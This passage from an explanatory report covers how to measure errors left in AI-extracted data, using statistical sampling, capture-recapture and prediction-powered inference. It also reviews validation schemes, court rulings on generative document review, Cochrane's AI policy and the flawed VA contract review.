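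The same problem affects the contracts. A sample of accepted fields would give an estimate of about 800 remaining errors. But if reviewers notice 80% of errors and wrongly change 0.5% of correct fields, they also leave about 270 errors in the 7,080 fields they check. That is an error rate of 3.8%, so a checked field is more than four times as likely to be wrong as an accepted field that nobody checked. The company therefore needs a second sample, drawn from the checked fields and reviewed by a different person.

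The elusion test remains popular because relevant documents are often rare. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II* points out that a random sample of the whole collection would then have to be very large to contain enough of them. But a low elusion rate is easy to misread. In the contracts, only 0.86% of accepted fields are wrong, but those fields account for 40% of the first model's errors.

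### When the people checking the sample are wrong

The rule of three assumes that people notice every error in the sample. If they notice only a share d of the errors, the upper limit on the error rate becomes 3 ÷ (n × d), where n is the number of fields checked. If they check 300 fields and find no errors, the limit is 1.25% if they notice 80% of errors and 2.5% if they notice 40%.

The reference standard can also contain mistakes. If people get 1% of the sampled values wrong, their mistakes will make up more than half of the apparent errors, so someone should recheck every mismatch before counting it as an extraction error.

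Rechecking mismatches can't reveal an error that the person and the models share. Having two people extract each sampled field independently helps catch these errors and also shows how often people disagree. Because raw agreement is high whenever nearly all the answers are right, *MIMIC-Note-Extract* reports agreement between its reviewers as Gwet's AC1, which, like kappa, adjusts for chance.

### Estimating unseen errors from the overlap

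Some people try to avoid sampling by using *capture–recapture*, a method biologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake. The same method seems to apply when two checking models search the same table for errors.

Song's experiment makes it possible to test this, because the number of planted errors was known. In the set of runs described earlier, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Claude had therefore found 35 of GPT-5.4's 64 errors, or 55%. If Claude found 55% of all the errors, the total would be

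56 × 64 ÷ 35 = about 102

The two reviewers found 85 different errors between them, so this estimate implies that they missed 17. They actually missed 65 of the 150 planted errors. The standard 95% confidence interval for the estimated total runs from about 89 to 115, well below the true total of 150.

The method fails because the errors that GPT-5.4 found were easier than average. Claude found 55% of the errors that GPT-5.4 found, but only 24% (21 of 86) of those it missed. Claude's real catch rate across both groups was 37%. Both models were also much better at finding some types of error than others. Averaged over all sessions, Claude found 48% of factual errors and 13% of errors involving missing context when working in a new session. GPT-5.4 found 58% and 26%, respectively, when it also had the original request.

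This positive dependence makes the overlap too large, so the formula underestimates how many errors are left. Suppose half of the 2,000 errors in the contracts are easy to catch and half are hard, and that two checking models each catch 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Even if the models work independently within each group, each finds 1,200 errors and they share 900. The formula then gives a total of 1,600 errors, which implies that the models missed 100 when they actually missed 500.

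Applying the formula separately to easy and hard errors would solve the problem in this example, but a company can't sort errors by difficulty before it finds them. It can apply the formula separately by field or document, but that may not be enough. Song's two reviewers together found fewer errors than independent reviewers would have, even after allowing for differences between the pieces of work.

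More elaborate statistical models have the same weakness. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, takes answers from several people or programs and estimates both the true answers and how often each source is wrong. It gives more weight to sources that usually agree with the others. In its basic form, it assumes that, given the true answer, the sources err independently. If two AI models both return 30 days for the catering contract, the method treats their agreement as evidence that 30 is right and that both are reliable, even if they made the same mistake.

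The Hui–Walter model, published in 1980, comes from medical testing. Two tests on one group of patients produce too few numbers to work out both tests' accuracy and the share of patients who are ill, so Hui and Walter used two groups with different rates of illness. Their method assumes that each test is equally accurate in both groups and, again, that the tests fail independently. For the contracts, the groups could be old scans and recent digital files, but a checking model may well catch a different share of the errors in each, which would violate the first assumption.

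Extended versions of both models allow for some dependence, but they need more sources, more groups or outside assumptions about how strong the dependence is. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen fields against the contracts avoids those assumptions. Overlap between AI models can still help a company decide where to look, but it shouldn't replace the sample.

### Correcting totals without correcting every record

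Sometimes the company needs an accurate total more than an accurate table. Suppose it wants to know how many of its contracts contain a clause allowing the supplier to raise prices. The models find the clause in 12.0% of all 5,000 contracts. People then read a random sample of 500, in which the models had found the clause in 12.4%, and they find it in 14.0%. The models' figure for the sample was 1.6 points too low, so the company adds 1.6 points to the overall figure:

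12.0% + (14.0% − 12.4%) = 13.6%

This method is called prediction-powered inference. For averages, it is an old survey-sampling technique known as the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to medians, regressions and other statistics.

People's answers alone would give 14.0%, which is also a fair estimate but a less precise one. For n contracts that people read and N that only the models read, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the margin of error as

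1.96 × √(variance of (model's answer − person's answer) ÷ n + variance of model's answers ÷ N)

An answer counts as 1 if the clause is there and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the models missed the clause in 10 of the 500 contracts and wrongly found it in 2. If N is 5,000, the margin is about 1.6 points, compared with 3.0 points using people's answers alone. To get the same margin without the models, people would have to read about 1,750 contracts. The method saves this reading because the models and people gave different answers in only 12 contracts. With a less accurate model, the correction would still be valid, but the margin would be wider.

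The method requires that the sample is random, that people's answers are right, and that nobody used the sampled contracts to tune the prompt. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) tested the method on simulated data and found its confidence intervals reliable. Treating a model's predictions as real data gave reliable results only under the unrealistic assumption that the model was exactly right. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for calculating how large the checked sample should be.

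The method can't correct individual records. It estimates that about 680 contracts contain the clause, not 600. The sample also suggests that the models missed the clause in roughly 100 contracts and wrongly reported it in 20, but the calculation doesn't identify which ones. The corrected total is good enough for estimating how much prices might rise across all suppliers, but a manager who has to respond to one supplier's price increase still needs to read that contract.

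### VALID, a full validation scheme

Flatiron Health, a company that supplies cancer data from medical records, has combined several of these checks into a scheme called VALID. Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, describe its three parts:

- Field by field, compare the model's answers with those of experts who read the same records.
- Run automatic checks for contradictions and implausible values.
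- Repeat a known analysis with the extracted data and see whether the result matches the one from human-extracted data or an outside source.

They also recommend calculating the scores separately for different groups of patients, in case the model works less well for some of them.

Cohen (2025), in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?*, explains why Flatiron goes beyond the first part. A date that is wrong by a few days may count as nearly right but still put a patient's treatments in the wrong order. A model can also be accurate across all patients but much less accurate for those who took one drug, and a researcher may want to study that group.

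Ward, Qian and colleagues, in *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer (PC) Real-World*, applied the scheme to 373,524 American patients with prostate cancer. For each field they tested, two people extracted the data for 349 to 500 patients. The model's F1 scores were 0.5% to 2.1% lower than the people's. In the repeated analysis, median survival for one group was 25.3 months in the model's data and 24.4 months in the human data. For another group, the medians were 15.8 and 15.9 months, respectively.

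A British test also used a source outside Flatiron, the national cancer registry. In *Extending the Validation of Accuracy for Large Language Model (LLM)-/Machine Learning (ML)-Extracted*, Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues compared extracted data on 13,901 patients with the registry. One-year survival for patients with stage IV cancer was 85.4% in the extracted data and 84.3% in the registry. The share of patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis was 18.6% in the extracted data and 16.4% in the registry.

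These results are encouraging, but Flatiron's own staff produced them. The two summaries report how far the model fell short of people, but not the error rate of either. The British test also counted a diagnosis date as correct if it was within 30 days, a margin that would be far too wide for a contract's end date. Matching survival figures are limited evidence of accuracy, because errors in individual records can cancel out in a median.

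The company could still copy the structure by having two people extract a sample of each important field, checking the whole table against rules, and comparing totals with its own records. If the extracted annual fees add up to $40 million and the accounts show payments of $55 million, something is wrong even if every sampled field was right. The company should also calculate error rates separately for scanned contracts, foreign-language contracts and each acquired business.

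### Planting test errors

A random sample of accepted fields measures how many errors remain, but it takes a lot of checking to find enough errors to measure the catch rate. Planting errors is quicker. The company changes some of the values in fields that people have confirmed as correct, then counts how many of the changes the checking model flags. If it flags 120 of 200, the catch rate for errors of that kind is 60%, give or take about 7 points. The unchanged fields give the false-alarm rate, once people have checked that the flags on them don't mark real errors.

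The result depends heavily on which errors the company plants. In Song's experiment, Claude planted one error of each of five types in every piece of work, although real errors aren't evenly split among types. In a new session, Claude caught 27% of the planted errors on average, but it would have caught 48% if they had all been factual and 13% if they had all involved missing context.

Random changes are also too easy to catch. If the company changes a notice period from 60 days to 47, any check that looks for the number in the contract will find the error. The first model's real mistakes can be numbers that do appear in the contract, like the catering contract's 30 days. The best errors to plant are therefore copies of mistakes that people have already found in random samples, such as values from superseded clauses or from the wrong party's obligations. These still leave out kinds of error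 that nobody has found yet, so the measured catch rate is likely to be too high.

Planted errors can test human reviewers in the same way. They should be rare enough that reviewers don't become unusually alert. The company also needs a log of every change so it can remove the planted errors before anyone uses the data.

### After a model update

These measurements apply to only one version of the system. A new model, a reworded prompt or different scanning software can change the error rate, and a provider may update a model without changing its name. Song recorded the models requested but couldn't confirm which versions had answered. A company should record the exact version wherever the provider reports it. It should also measure error rates only after it has stopped changing the system, as *MIMIC-Note-Extract* did.

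The number of flags is an unreliable sign of drift. If flags fall by a third after an update, the first model may be making fewer mistakes, or the two models may have become more alike and now agree on more wrong answers. The company can tell which only by checking a new sample of accepted fields.

The company can compare versions with less checking if it keeps a fixed set of contracts with carefully checked answers and runs every new version on it. Suppose the set has 500 contracts, or 10,000 fields, and the new version gives a different answer in 60 of them. Only those 60 fields can have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If 35 wrong answers are now right and 25 right answers are now wrong, the update has removed a net 10 errors. The company should still look at the 25, because new errors in notice periods would matter more than corrected postal addresses.

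A fixed set gradually becomes less useful as people tune the prompt to it, and it can't show how the models handle new kinds of contract, so the company also needs to keep drawing random samples from incoming work. Checking 100 accepted fields a month takes about two and a half hours. Finding no errors for three months in a row would indicate an error rate below about 1%, provided the system didn't change during that time.

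## What do courts, research bodies and companies require, and what do they do?

A company that extracts data from its own supplier contracts can decide for itself how carefully to measure the remaining errors. In a lawsuit, it may have to satisfy its opponent and a judge, and researchers publishing a medical review have to satisfy the publisher. The rules for lawsuits and medical reviews deal mostly with who is responsible and what to disclose, and they seldom set a limit on errors.

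### From human readers to generative models in litigation

US lawyers call the exchange of relevant documents discovery. They once read every document that might be relevant, but as collections grew, they began narrowing them with keyword searches and later with software. Lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from the sample to rank the rest by how closely they resemble the relevant ones. A federal judge in New York approved this method, called *technology-assisted review*, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012, and the High Court in London approved it in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* in 2016.

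A generative model judges each document against a written description of what is relevant and doesn't need a marked sample, so a badly worded description can affect every document. In November 2025, the two sides in *EEOC v. Tesla* proposed a protocol that named generative AI as an agreed method. TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) calls this one of the earliest court-recognised examples, and perhaps the first. Because both sides had agreed to the method, the case didn't test whether a court would allow it over an objection.

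*The Scaffolding*, by Malhotra and Lombardo, reports that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler issued an order in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* on 30 June 2026 about LinkedIn's use of Relativity aiR, a generative review tool. HaystackID's *“Search, Forward” with AI* explains that the tool made the final decision on whether each document was relevant, and that lawyers checked samples of each type of decision. Before using the tool, LinkedIn had removed documents from the collection with keyword searches.

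The plaintiffs argued that LinkedIn shouldn't have filtered the documents with search terms before running the tool. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) says they lost this point because they never showed that the search terms were too narrow. The court told the two sides to discuss the terms and noted that running the tool on every document from all 19 people whose files were in question would cost too much for the case.

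When keywords exclude a relevant document before it reaches the model, a sample of the documents the model rejected can't include it. The same problem arises in contract review when a search step drops an amendment before extraction. Measuring how many relevant documents were missed in total also requires a sample of the documents the filter removed.

The plaintiffs also wanted figures, including error rates, the number of reviewers and an estimate from an elusion test, which samples the discarded documents. The court refused to order these because LinkedIn had already disclosed what the parties' written agreement required, and the plaintiffs hadn't identified a specific fault in what it produced. The only fault they named, according to DLA Piper (2026), was that the tool's target population contained 204,444 documents.

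Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* points out that this puts the burden on the plaintiffs, who must identify a deficiency before they can see the quality figures. This is hard to do because those figures are the most direct evidence of a deficiency. The plaintiffs' best alternative is probably to look for documents that LinkedIn should have handed over and that they know about from another source, such as an email that a witness kept.

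According to New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026), the court treated the tool as a form of technology-assisted review and asked whether its use was reasonable and proportionate. That standard doesn't require a party to show that a model finds as many relevant documents as lawyers would, so the ruling also leaves open how generative review compares with human review.

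To show this, a comparison would have to report each method's recall and its precision, the share of documents marked relevant that really are. Experts would have to judge a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how either method had marked the documents. Readers would also want to know whether the tool's seller had paid for the test.

### When courts and parties set stricter terms

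Two days after the LinkedIn order, another judge in the same district ruled differently in *FTC v. Uber*, in a dispute over the older kind of ranking software. According to DISCO, which sells review software, the parties had no agreement on disclosure, and the Federal Trade Commission had specifically challenged the share of documents that the tool found relevant. The court ordered Uber to hand over a sample of the documents marked irrelevant in the tool's training set.

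Courts sometimes order similar checks on people's work. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes a June 2025 order in lawsuits by Uber passengers over sexual assault. The order let Uber examine samples of certain plaintiffs' social media activity, see which items their lawyers had marked as relevant, and dispute those decisions.

The most detailed terms are in a protocol that a California magistrate judge approved in *James v. Cerebras* in early July 2026. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the protocol requires logs of each side's prompt changes, a sample of the discarded documents at 95% confidence, and an elusion rate of no more than 3%. Twigger, who hosts a podcast on electronic evidence, explains that the federal rules don't require a party to disclose its prompts, validation method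 or elusion rate. These duties exist because the two sides agreed to them. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) advises parties who want such figures to write them into the protocol before discovery begins.

How strict a 3% limit is depends on how common relevant documents are. Suppose a tool marks 50,000 of a million documents as relevant and is right about 30,000 of them. If 3% of the other 950,000 are relevant, it has missed 28,500, and its recall is only 51%. The limit would be useless for the supplier contracts, because the first model's output is wrong on 2% of fields and would pass without any checking.

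It also matters whether the 3% limit applies to the estimated rate or to the highest plausible rate. If people read 100 discarded documents and find three relevant ones, the estimate is 3%, but the true rate could be nearly 8%. By the rule of three, a sample of 100 would have to contain no relevant documents to put the true rate below about 3%. Anyone who copies the limit should say which rate they mean.

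### May a second model replace a second person in research?

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care, issued a joint position with three partner organisations in November 2025. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. A person must oversee its use, and the review authors remain responsible for the content.

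Authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, and the statement explicitly includes data extraction. They should report:

- the tool's name, version and date of use, and what they used it for
- why it was suitable, with evidence of how well it performs
- its limitations, and any interest the authors have in it

Where practical, they should also publish the prompts and outputs and describe how they verified the results.

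In the statement, Flemyng and colleagues don't say whether a second model may replace the second person in data extraction. Their closest remark is about rapid reviews, in which one person often decides alone which abstracts to keep. That person has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, and Flemyng and colleagues suggest that AI could reduce this risk by acting as a second reviewer. But this suggestion concerns choosing studies, not extracting data, and the AI would join a lone reviewer rather than replace a second one.

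RAISE, an initiative on the responsible use of AI in research reviews that Cochrane helps to lead, published more detailed guidance in March 2026. Cochrane reproduces the guidance's five categories of AI use, two of which matter most here. Under "human verification required", a person typically reads the whole output and corrects any errors. Under "requires validation within the review", authors may use the output if they test the tool on their own review and find it adequate, for example because it performs as well as people.

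Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* places the company's own extraction tool in the second category, so users can either verify everything or validate the tool. Nested Knowledge sells the tool and describes the guide as its own interpretation. If that interpretation is right, a review team could use a second model instead of a second person, provided the team tested that arrangement on its own material. The test would have to include answers on which the models agreed, since otherwise it would miss their shared errors.

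"As well as people" may also be a lower standard than it sounds. In the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, 11% of the data items were wrong when people did all the work. At that rate, the data extracted from the supplier contracts would contain 11,000 wrong fields. Cochrane said in 2025 that there was no consensus on how accurate AI should be, partly because people often wrongly assume that human work is perfect.

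The protocol *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* describes a study that compares AI tools with people working without AI on three tasks, including data extraction. Cochrane says the study has criteria for sensitivity, the proportion of errors and usability, and can drop tools that don't meet them. The study began with Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, chosen from 48 submissions, and Cochrane expected results in the latter part of 2026.

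Cochrane and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, fund CESAR. Gartlehner discloses in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that RTI International, one of his two listed affiliations, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He reports no personal ties to either tool. The investment is a good reason for someone outside RTI to judge the disputed answers, though it doesn't invalidate the study.

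### What UK business leaders say they do

Companies that check their own internal data have no equivalent of a court protocol or a journal's rules, and there is little public evidence of what they do. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports a survey of UK business leaders by the market research company GWI. In the survey, 36% said they cross-check AI output with a different AI tool, 29% said they verify it "most of the time", and 31% said they check only occasionally.

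ITPro doesn't give the number of people surveyed or the wording of the questions, or say whether the 36% use a second tool instead of a human check or in addition to one. A leader who pastes an answer into another chatbot once a month might choose the same option as one whose company runs a second model on every document. The survey suggests that using one AI tool to check another is common, but it doesn't show how many companies use layered review or how many errors such review catches.

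More than half of the leaders (56%) also said they had relied on AI output for a major decision and later learned that the output was wrong or misleading. The true share could be higher, because leaders could not report errors they had not discovered, or lower, if some blamed AI for decisions that went wrong for other reasons. ITPro describes the 26% who reported financial losses as "more than half", which is wrong whether the percentage refers to all the leaders or only to those who had made such a decision.

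GWI sells data from surveys of people, so it benefits if companies distrust AI-generated insights. Still, its respondents disagreed widely about who is responsible when an AI-informed decision goes wrong: 34% said responsibility is shared, 23% named the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee who used the output. If leaders within one company disagree this much, nobody may feel responsible for checking.

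### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, a programmer working for the US Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, used AI to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). He finished the first version of his code on his second day in the job. It labelled more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel them. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts.

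The program first used a model to extract details such as the contract number and total value, then made a second call to a model to decide whether the VA needed the contract. ProPublica found that both steps used only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or roughly 2,500 words. The second call didn't check the extracted values, and it couldn't have found anything in the later pages.

The model gave about 1,100 contracts a value of $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It had sometimes read an outdated version of the contract and sometimes taken an unrelated number from the page. For one contract, which covered maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, the model returned "not found" for every field, yet the program still marked the contract as "munchable".

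A second model reading the same 10,000 characters might well have repeated many of these errors, because the input was incomplete or out of date. Simpler checks would have worked better. Sorting the table by value would have shown about 1,100 contracts with the same price, together worth about $37 billion. Experts told ProPublica that the correct values were already in public databases such as USASpending, so a program could have checked the extracted values against them. A rule sending any contract with empty fields to a person would have stopped the ceiling-lift decision.

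It is unclear how much harm the wrong values did. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the errors and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The VA said that its employees reviewed each decision several times. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, but it didn't show that a wrong value had caused any of those cancellations.

The human review is hard to assess from outside. Many VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. In a round before Lavingia's program existed, some staff had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited their responses to 255 characters. Democratic members of a Senate committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts. ProPublica reported that the VA's lists had left out dozens and contained significant errors, and that two senators had asked the agency's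 inspector general to investigate.

### A dataset that publishes its checking rules

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) collected rules on general-purpose AI from 19 countries and the European Union for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They recorded each relevant provision with details such as who it binds and whether it is law. People extracted 116 of the 587 records by hand, and Claude Opus helped extract 373 from original texts and 98 from translations.

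The model found possible provisions and proposed a value for each field. A researcher then compared every provision with the original text and confirmed or corrected every field before accepting the record. Each model-assisted record had a confidence flag, and two researchers had to check any record flagged as low confidence. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction, and their view overrode any model-assisted entry it contradicted.

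Schwab and colleagues used a second model only for translation. For texts in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, Claude Opus and Mistral translated passages back and forth, and people looked at any important differences. The dataset keeps the original wording beside the English so that a reader who knows the language can check the entry.

A researcher could record a "confirmed absence" only after completing a predefined search of the jurisdiction's sources and finding no rule. If the search was incomplete, the entry became "coverage uncertain". This distinction is especially useful for contracts. If the liability cap cell for a supplier contract is empty, it could mean that the contract has no cap or that nobody looked in the annexes.

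Automation bias may still have affected the researchers, because they saw the model's proposed values while checking. In the paper's statement on its use of language models, they also don't report how many values they corrected. Publishing that number would have taken almost no extra work, since they had already done the checking, and other teams could have used it to judge how far to trust the model on legal texts.

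### Who answers for an error, and what counts as a check

The table compares these cases. A rule on human checking can require only that someone looks, or that few enough errors remain.

| Setting | Who answers for a remaining error | Record required or kept | How the rule defines the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Schulte v. LinkedIn* | The side producing the documents | Notice that it would use such a tool | Occurrence: lawyers check samples |
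| *James v. Cerebras* | The side producing the documents | Prompt logs and validation results | Effect: at most 3% elusion |
| Cochrane reviews | The authors | Tool, version, purpose, evidence and limitations | Occurrence if people check all the output; effect if authors validate the tool |
| Schwab and colleagues | The authors | Original text and confidence flags | Occurrence: a researcher checks every field |
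| VA contracts | Unclear to many staff | Lists with omissions and errors | Occurrence: employees review each decision |

Most of these rules require only that a check takes place, which is easy to prove but is little indication of whether the data is accurate. A reviewer who approves 500 fields in an hour meets a requirement for human review as fully as one who reads every contract. Reviewers miss many errors even when they try to find them, so a signature is weak evidence that a field is right.

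Rules that set a required result are better, but only if the threshold suits the use. The company should set its own maximum error rate for each important field. For notice periods, it might require an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence, measured on a random sample. It should keep the sample, the prompts and the model versions so someone else can repeat the measurement.

One named person should decide whether the data pass, with the authority to stop their use. The company should also read its agreement with the AI provider before relying on the provider to pay for mistakes. In GWI's survey, 22% of leaders hold the provider responsible, and they may be relying on it to pay. If the provider accepts no liability for wrong output, the company will have to pay for a missed notice date itself.
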